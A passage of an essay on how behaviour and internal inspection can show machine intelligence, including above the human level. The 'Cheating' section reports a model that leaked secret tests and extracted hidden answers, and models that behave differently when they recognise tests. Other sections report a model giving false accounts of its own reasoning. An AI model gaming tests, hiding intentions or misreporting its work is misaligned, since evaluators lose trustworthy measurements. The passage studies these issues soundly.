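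Chollet would therefore reject Chen and colleagues' comparison of the slow and the fast chess master, and call the faster learner more intelligent if they started equal. Their learning speed matters a great deal for predicting which of them would do better at a new game, though not for a club choosing a player for its next chess match.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to measure learning by behaviour as far as possible. In the third, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions and must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, had about 500 members of the public play. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, in its most favourable conditions, needed fewer actions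 than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that models would still need many more actions than people, even when the models succeeded.

This is much better evidence of efficient learning than a score on familiar problems. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gets during the game. People start with a lifetime of handling objects and playing games, while Astra started with whatever OpenAI had trained it on. We can't tell from the number of actions which of them had more relevant practice.

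### Where does the system end?

Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The table gives its scores at several settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
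| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning, and condensed the record of the game when it grew long.

OpenAI had noticed that memory mattered two months earlier, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, and discarded the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each time from what was left of the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on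 the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but the foundation ran Astra's tests itself and found an even larger gap in points.

Careless comparisons between scores from different harnesses are very misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press, including TNW itself, widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large improvement.

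We need to say what system we are testing before we ask which of Astra's two scores is the real one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent built on a language model as the model plus its harness. By this definition, ARC Prize tested two agents that shared a model. ARC Prize also uses the two harnesses to answer different questions. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory its makers designed for it.

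The higher score is the better guide to the model's capacity. The extra software that OpenAI describes keeps and condenses records but contains no advice about the games, so the skill in playing them must come from the model. This conclusion would change if the harness included a maze-solving program that the company's engineers had written after seeing the mazes. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver. That was the model's achievement, although the human players had no such tools. The same question of what to count as part of the system arises with a tax office. The office would do badly if an examiner took away its files, but few people would take that result as a measure of its true ability.

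### Cheating

Sometimes the system cheats on the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

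METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.
- If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then have no results at all.

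The choice of marking rule changes the result by a factor of more than twenty. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it treats a model that cheated as one that couldn't solve the problem. Counting cheating as success is no better, because stealing the answer to a forty-hour task may take only an hour's work. Cheating does take some ability, and finding a flaw in the examiners' software may be harder than the task, but as with Hans, this is a different ability from the one the task was meant to measure.

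METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and the model's other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. Closing the loopholes in the tasks and running them again could give a better figure. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help.

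A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they wrote this. METR also saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. It found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle this, and that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems.

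### How a language model adds

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gives a more general reason for looking inside. He argues that there are hard limits to what anyone can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should stop pursuing high scores and find the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. He connects the problem with Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. SWE-bench Verified is a fair example of such a measure.

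The law also applies to inspection. If developers train a model until its internal processing looks right to an inspector, they may only teach it to look right. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models on the contents of their written reasoning, because such training would pressure the models to hide their intentions.

Some of the best evidence for Millière's position comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how one of these models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what they found when the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the total was while another worked out the last digit exactly, and a total in the nineties that ends in five must be 95. The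 model did not look up the answer in a memorised table of sums, or add the units and carry the one as children learn to do at school.

When Claude was asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. A judge who asked Claude for its method would therefore have got a clear, sensible but false account. Claude might still do well in an oral exam like Turing's, but its replies are poor evidence of how it works.

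This limits what conversation can reveal, but it has little bearing on whether Claude can add. People are often wrong about how they do things, and most of us couldn't explain how we recognise a friend's face. Claude's unfamiliar method doesn't count against it either, just as different processing didn't count against Block's Martians. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives another account, in which language models represent numbers as helices and add by manipulating them. If both accounts are right about the models they describe, there are at least two strange ways of adding correctly.

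Looking inside is more useful when the answer itself is in doubt. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing steps that led there. A reader who saw only the written steps could easily have mistaken them for a solution. But a behavioural test could also expose this, if the examiner gave a wrong hint and Claude produced equally neat steps to the wrong answer.

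### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved as it did. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's laws.

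Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, to predict the next position. On systems it hadn't seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means it accounts for all the variation in the positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already used Newton's law should have needed very little help.

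Vafa and colleagues next trained the model on forces in ten thousand solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five different samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass, and left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search found the correct law every time.

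Vafa and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer general understanding from one excellent score. It came from a behavioural test, although it is often used as evidence for looking inside. They gave the network new tasks and compared its answers with those of a system that knew the law. They avoided relying on the network's internal workings, partly because these are hard to understand and partly because what researchers find there may not match how a model behaves on new data. Their test does need more access than Turing's interrogator had, because they had to train the network further.

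They used the same approach on the board game Othello. Yetman had cited a network's legal moves as evidence against mere lookup, and legal moves may also seem to show that a network keeps track of the whole board. Vafa and colleagues attached random yes-or-no labels to board positions, trained networks on a few examples, and asked for labels on other games. They calculated two scores:

- *Respecting state* is the probability that a network gives the same label to two games that have reached the same position.
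- *Distinguishing state* is one minus the probability that it gives the same label to two games that have reached different positions.

A network needs to do well on both measures, because one that always output "yes" would get a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer that had never seen an Othello game before this training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped.

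Many different Othello positions have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the wrong board allowed the same moves as the right one. The network seems to have tracked only as much of the position as it needed to find legal moves, which is more than looking up old games but less than tracking the whole board.

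The network's failure to learn the law of gravity supports only a limited conclusion, though. Kepler was intelligent, and he didn't know the law either. The network was also small and trained only on orbits. The experiment shows that it lacked one kind of general knowledge, but not that networks of this type can't acquire it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) then looked inside the same network to find out why it had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its internal representation that corresponded to position, and found only a rough one, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances inaccurately will have trouble discovering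 a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues tested this diagnosis by building networks that took coordinates as continuous numbers, and by adding noise in training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. These networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted a network to the most recent positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to the whole path, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Inspection had helped them find and fix the fault more directly than the behavioural test alone could have, but they looked for a fault because the network had failed a test.

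### The limits of inspection

Anyone with a neural network's weights, the numbers it has learned, has complete information about its structure and can calculate its response to any input by running it. But nobody can yet tell from the weights what the network can do. OpenAI had full access to GPT-5.6 Sol and was still puzzled by its low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI read Sol's attempts, changed the harness and ran the games again, and found that Sol could do better.

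Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that some of what the researchers see may come from their tools rather than from the model. In 2025 they needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. They set out to show that Claude writes verse without planning ahead, but found that it chooses a rhyme before it starts the line.

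To check such a claim, researchers changed something inside the model and observed what it wrote. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and had planned to end the second with "rabbit". When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and got Sacramento instead of Austin. Pfungst had tested his theory similarly, by moving his head at the wrong moment and seeing whether Hans stopped tapping. If changing a pattern that an inspector calls "Texas" doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the model might never use that pattern.

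### When the two disagree

An inspector's findings should override a good score when they show that the answers came from a source that won't be available elsewhere, such as a human operator, a remembered fix or a stolen copy of the tests. The examiner can check such a finding by blocking the source. If the score doesn't fall, the finding didn't matter. The only exception would be a complete lookup machine, which stores an answer to every possible question and which nobody can build. The inspector could object to how it worked, but no further question could confirm his objection.

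He has no such case if he can only say that the method is simple, strange or not how people do it. Behaviour should then overrule inspection, provided the system keeps succeeding on varied problems it can't have prepared for. The orbit network could predict an orbit, though someone who had seen only the blurred clouds inside it might well have concluded that it couldn't.

On a well-controlled test, a low score deserves less trust than a high one, because a model can fail for many reasons besides lacking the ability. It may have lost its memory between moves, been marked wrong for not using a particular function name, or held back on purpose. If inspecting the model suggests that it has an ability it didn't show, that is a good reason to retest it under different conditions. If it still fails after better instructions, a better harness and further training, the inspector has probably misread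 the evidence.

The case for inspecting a system's internal processing is strongest when a fair test is impossible. Nobody can safely test what a system would do with control of a power grid, and a system that can recognise tests may behave differently during them. In such cases, even a partial view of its internal processing could rightly count for more than a long record of good results.

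## How can behaviour show intelligence above the human level?

A beginner at chess watches a player give up a rook and get nothing in return. The move may be a blunder, or it may start an attack that wins in twelve moves, and she doesn't play well enough to tell which. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that hardly any professional would have played. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

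Most examiners know more than the people they examine, so they can compare each answer with the one they would have given. Human examiners can't do this when the ability being tested is above the human level. They may mark a brilliant answer wrong, or a confident but muddled one right, because they can't follow it. To test for superhuman ability, they need a way to recognise successes they couldn't have produced themselves.

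### Judging results instead of moves

In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to foresee either man's moves. If he had to guess, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both of them. He concluded that believing Kasparov was the better player meant expecting the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov, without predicting the moves that would lead there.

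The same thing happens when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at any junction, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport. You only need to know that he wants to get you there, can plan a route, and knows the city.

Chess ratings turn this kind of prediction into a measurement. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

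| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

After each game, a player's rating rises if they did better than expected and falls if they did worse. If the adjustment factor is 20, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. The official who keeps the ratings has to know who won but doesn't have to understand the moves.

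Comparing players by their results against each other works just as well when both are better than any human. Suppose a program averages 0.91 points a game against the best human player, and a newer program averages 0.91 against the first. The newer program would then be rated about 800 rating points above the human, who should expect to score one point in a hundred games against it. A fairly short match can also be informative, because if two players were equally good and never drew, a given player would win nine or more games out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time.

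The step from the first program to the second assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. But the newer program might have learned to exploit a weakness peculiar to the older one, and be no better against people. In *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, apriiori (2025) quotes a story in which a character describes many small differences in skill, in different sorts of position, which mostly, but not always, favour the same player. A rating summarises these differences across the positions that usually come up in play.

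Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that many unintelligent things also have predictable results. We can't calculate the path of a ball through a pinball machine, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a fair coin, which lands unpredictably on each toss but comes up heads about half the time in a long series.

We can distinguish the driver from the pinball by getting in their way. If the police close a road, the driver takes another, even if it leads away from the airport at first. If somebody covers the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. You can work out where the ball will go from how it bounces and falls, but you have to know that Kasparov is trying to win to predict the result of his game.

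A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because it does respond to interference. If you open a window, it keeps the heating on for longer and the room stays close to twenty degrees. One reader argued that Kasparov, the driver and the thermostat are all control systems, which vary their actions to keep the result the same. That seems right, so reliable results under interference show only that a system is pursuing something. To say how intelligent it is, we also need to know how hard the result was to achieve and what advantages the system had.

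Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes what happens if we ignore advantages other than intelligence. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and somebody asked him whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, powerful people succeed mostly because others accept their authority and cooperate with them.

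Chess largely avoids this difficulty because both players start with the same pieces. Tournament bridge avoids it by giving the same cards to different pairs at different tables. Outside games, a judge can ask how other people did in the same job with the same resources, or how the successful person did after moving to a worse job. Neither comparison is as well controlled as a chess match, but without one of them we can infer little from a good result about the intelligence of whoever achieved it.

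### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how hard a result is to achieve in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the possible outcomes, and count those that the system would like at least as much as the one it got. The smaller their share of the total, the smaller the target it has hit. Optimisation power in bits is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

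If only 1 outcome in 1,024 would match or beat the result, the result is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives the example of a system that gets the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes, or one in four, are at least as good, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimisation.

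Suppose a dispatcher must choose among the 3,628,800 possible orders for ten deliveries, and 3,543 of them, including his own choice, give a route no longer than his. That is about one in 1,024, so his choice shows 10 bits of optimisation. If one order gives a shorter route than all the others, choosing it shows nearly 22 bits. A judge who could not have planned such a good route can still have a computer list the orders and count those with shorter routes.

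The scale extends above the human level. If the best human planners reach 15 bits on some harder problem and a program reaches 20, the humans' routes rank among the best 1 in 33,000 and the program's among the best 1 in a million.

To use the measure, the judge has to know what the system is trying to do. If she thinks the dispatcher wants short routes when he is avoiding a low bridge, his routes will look poor. A wrong guess about the goal can also make her overrate a system. Any particular series of thirty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so if she supposes that some mind wanted exactly that series, she will credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal to something only if doing so describes its behaviour more briefly than listing the events would. In practice, the judge could infer a goal from part of the system's behaviour and then check whether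 it predicts the rest.

She also needs a set of possible outcomes, and some idea of how likely each would be if nobody were trying. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls this the default distribution. In the delivery problem, she can treat all the orders as equally likely, but there is no obvious default for the results of a peace negotiation. One reader of the review thought that finding the right default was practically the whole problem, since it amounts to knowing which things are hard. Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that nobody can measure optimisation power on a real-world problem. He saw it as an ideal that practical methods could approximate.

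A rare result can also be easy to get. A commenter on that essay compared two tasks for a program: outputting ten million identical bits, and outputting ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as a music file. Only two outputs satisfy the first requirement, so meeting it scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a beginner can write the program in a minute. The song scores lower because far more outputs satisfy the second requirement.

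Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try outputs at random and learn whether each was right. It looks easy to us because we see the short program without noticing any effort. This explains our reaction, but in saying it he concedes that the number of bits doesn't measure how much intelligence a task requires. A reader of the review raised the same problem with another example, in which you have two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other gets you a taco. Pressing the first exerts vastly more optimisation power, but anyone could do it.

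Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, rather than as optimisation power alone, so the resources a system uses count against it. Otherwise natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years to design living things, would look more intelligent than human engineers. The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing bits of optimisation power by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was naive. If one mind reaches 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for ranking only some pairs of minds.

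The measure is therefore useful for well-defined problems, such as planning routes or designing a circuit, where we know the goal and can list or sample the alternatives. It gives a judge good grounds for calling a particular result superhuman, but she needs another method to combine results from many different problems.

### Scoring a system in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many kinds of environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. Legg and Hutter use rewards, much as dog trainers do, because many agents couldn't understand an explanation of the goal.

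Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the guess is right, the player keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who notices will earn more by changing the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. Their definition is purely behavioural, because only the agent's choices affect its score, whether the agent is a program or a person pressing buttons.

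They take every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all these environments, of

2^(−*K*) × the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there.

*K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. The weights also keep the sum finite, even though there are infinitely many environments.

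In a toy case with only three environments, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3, two very different systems can get the same score.

| *K* | Weight | System A earns | System B earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.625 | 0.625 |

A is perfect in the simplest environment but useless in the most complex one. B is perfect in the two more complex environments but gets only half the reward in the simplest. Many people would call B more intelligent, but the measure ranks them equally.

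The measure is well suited to testing above the human level because the judge only has to read off the reward. She needn't know the best strategy, or whether one exists. The measure covers any degree of ability, from the simplest reactive machine to Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Unlike Chollet's definition of intelligence, it counts only the reward an agent earns and makes no adjustment for what the agent knew beforehand.

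One serious objection is that nobody can compute *K* in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest that simulates an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for ever, and there is no general method for finding out which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

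For a practical test, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests running the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure such as Levin's, which also accounts for how long a program runs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes using games as the environments. The unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are a small sample of a similar kind, though their designers meant them to be manageable for people.

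Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses Kolmogorov complexity (*K*) in a different definition and answers the same objection. He says nobody needs to compute *K*, because it is an ideal that real interrogators approximate, and more intelligent interrogators get closer to it. This is a fair defence of a definition, but it is less reassuring to a judge testing something more intelligent than herself, because she still has no idea how far from the ideal she might be.

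A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer with its own programming language. The program for a chess environment can be very short if that language has a built-in command for chess, but it might take thousands of bits in another language. Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, treats this as a minor matter. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program for each environment by at most a fixed number of bits, so they propose picking one machine and keeping to it.

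In sequence prediction, a fixed number of bits usually does little harm, since it adds only a limited number of errors to a prediction that might run for ever. In the intelligence measure, those bits are in the exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Even small differences can reverse a ranking. If the complexities of the three environments in the table were 1, 3 and 4 on a different machine, A would score 0.5625 and B 0.4375. If they were 3, 2 and 1, B would lead by 0.8125 to 0.25.

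Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". They also find that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave disastrously, even though AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same machine. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how a judge could choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment of her choice.

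One response is to require a natural reference machine, such as the one with the fewest internal states. Another is to accept only machines that some standard machine can simulate with a short program. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that we would then have to choose the standard machine, which is the same problem. A judge can at least avoid rigging the result by fixing an ordinary programming language before she sees the competitors. But if another reasonable language would have reversed the ranking, she shouldn't claim to have discovered which competitor is more intelligent.

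### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Someone who looks for a factor of 10,403 by dividing by each prime number in turn will need twenty-six attempts to reach 101, but anyone who is told that the answer is 101 × 103 can check it with one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking becomes enormous for larger numbers. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years' work by a single processor core, and a laptop can check their answer almost instantly.

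Tasks like this let a weaker judge test a stronger candidate directly. In Shieber's example of an interactive proof, Victoria could confirm that Peter recognised networks she had no time to analyse herself.

Formal proofs are perhaps the best example. A mathematician or a machine writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a fairly simple program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules. The checker has no mathematical insight, but it can confirm a proof that is too long for any person to follow. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means, since a machine could correctly prove a trivial theorem whose name makes it sound important.

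Unsolved problems are particularly useful tests of intelligence above the human level, because a system's training text cannot contain a solution unless someone had already found one without announcing it. If a system proves a result that many able mathematicians have spent years trying to prove, the proof is good evidence that the system's ability exceeds theirs in at least one respect. If hardly anyone has tried, the proof may show only that the problem had received little attention.

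A correct answer doesn't show how general the system's ability is. The program that factored a 250-digit number did what no person could do by hand, but it can't do anything else. The judge should therefore set many kinds of problem whose answers can be checked. The judge should also decide beforehand how much computing each candidate may use, just as a chess match gives both players the same amount of time.

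A judge who can't forecast anything herself can still tell which of two forecasters did better, once the outcomes are known. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters are given the same hundred events, ninety of which occur. If one gives every event a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives every event 70 per cent, the first gets an average score of 0.09 and the second gets 0.13.

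She does have to wait for the results, so this is a poor way to test forecasts about the next century. She also needs many questions that don't all depend on the same event. A person who made fifty forecasts that all assumed a recession might do very well simply because one happened.

Many important questions have no such check. Choi limits his claims to domains where a correct output can be specified, which excludes much of what politicians and judges decide. Suppose a system recommends a new constitution. We could test some of its predictions about how the courts would behave, but not whether it had struck the right balance between liberty and order. People who can't check the answer may rely on how convincing the explanation is. A system that was more persuasive than people could then get high marks for bad advice, so the test would be least reliable for the systems we most wanted to examine.

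### Errors that you cannot predict

Yudkowsky suggested that a weaker judge could also use her own knowledge to try to predict the system's mistakes, rather than to mark its answers. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it takes. Both definitions apply within a particular domain, such as chess or share prices.

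An epistemically efficient agent can make large errors, for example in estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because it could have followed the same reasoning and corrected the estimate itself.

The usual example is the price of a share that many people trade. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and next month it is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. Today's price is certain to be wrong by $20, but nobody knows in which direction. If investors could tell that the price would rise to $120, they would buy now and push it up until the opportunity had gone. According to Arbital, anyone who claims they can predict monthly changes of 10 per cent in the share prices of large American companies is therefore probably mistaken.

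A director who knows that her company will announce a merger tomorrow can probably predict its share price. If so, the market is efficient relative to an ordinary investor but not relative to her. The price is the same for both, so efficiency cannot be a property of the price alone.

Chess is the corresponding example of instrumental efficiency. If an engine's move seems absurd to an ordinary player, he should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks or that his own idea is flawed. He can't improve on the engine's play by thinking about the board. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might sometimes find a better move, and Arbital did not regard the chess programs of the time as efficient relative to the best human players. A stronger engine might find many better moves. Instrumental efficiency thus looks like "a relative attribute, not an absolute one", in the words of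 a reply on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*.

The definitions suggest a behavioural test. Suppose a system forecasts what two hundred bridges will cost, and an engineer suspects that it always underestimates. Before the bridges are finished, she writes down her own figures, each 10 per cent higher than the system's. If hers are closer on average, by more than luck would explain, the system isn't epistemically efficient relative to her. If hers are worse, she has ruled out one suspected bias, and other people can try other corrections. Confidence in the system's efficiency should grow with the number and ability of the people who have tried to beat it and failed.

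Instrumental efficiency is harder to test. In chess, we can return to the same position and play on from both the engine's move and the grandmaster's. But a government can't run the same year twice with different budgets, and a company can compare two ways of launching a product only if it can divide its customers into similar groups.

A system should get the benefit of the doubt only in domains where its record supports it, because assuming that it is efficient would excuse anything it did. An ordinary player is right to trust the engine's strange move because engines have an overwhelming record of winning. But one commenter on Arbital's page estimated that when Google Maps seems to suggest a stupid route, the route really is stupid about 40 per cent of the time.

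Efficiency in one domain may also require very little intelligence. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that fits on a sheet of paper, so a child who has learnt it is efficient relative to the whole human race. This is why Arbital's criterion for superintelligence covers every domain. Under it, an agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in each one would almost surely be superintelligent.

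That condition is probably sufficient, but it is a strange place to draw the line. A system might be far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion while making one predictable error about, say, the price of second-hand furniture. It would then fail the condition without being any less remarkable. A commenter on Arbital's page made a similar complaint, that nothing much changes when a system goes from being smarter than humans in some ways to being smarter in every way. Efficiency also tells us nothing about the size of the lead, since an agent that always did exactly as well as your best idea would qualify. (Whether firms are efficient in this sense is a question for later.)

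### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise the idea that AI systems progress along a single line from narrow ability through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and argue that AI systems are likely to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman performance in some areas and poor performance in others. Such a system can also produce a brilliant insight and a silly error within the same area. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which surpass people at some tasks and fall well short at others.

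They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they deny that anyone can reduce this capacity to one number without arbitrary choices. Getting one number would require dividing all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, and combining the results. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, just as plausible, might give a very different figure. The dependence of Legg and Hutter's measure on a reference machine is an exact version of this problem.

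Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to doubt that we can avoid this problem by finding a general ability that lies behind success at everything. IQ tests may partly measure such an ability in people, but the correlations behind them come from a single species. They also argue that human abilities are less general than we suppose. People do badly in the deep sea or interstellar space and can't sense electric fields in water, but we don't notice these limits because we set the tests.

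Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by altering the picture in ways people don't notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs don't really understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the programs are responding consistently to features of the picture that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without making us doubt that people are intelligent. On their view, we can't infer much about a system's other abilities from a bizarre mistake, which reveals a blind spot, or from a high score on an IQ test, which reveals skill at IQ tests.

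They recommend giving up the categories of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, which goes further than their argument requires. Systems A and B in the table were hard to rank because each did better than the other in at least one environment. But a system that earned the full reward in all three environments would beat both of them, whatever weights the reference machine assigned. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, we can rank them without deciding how much each task matters.

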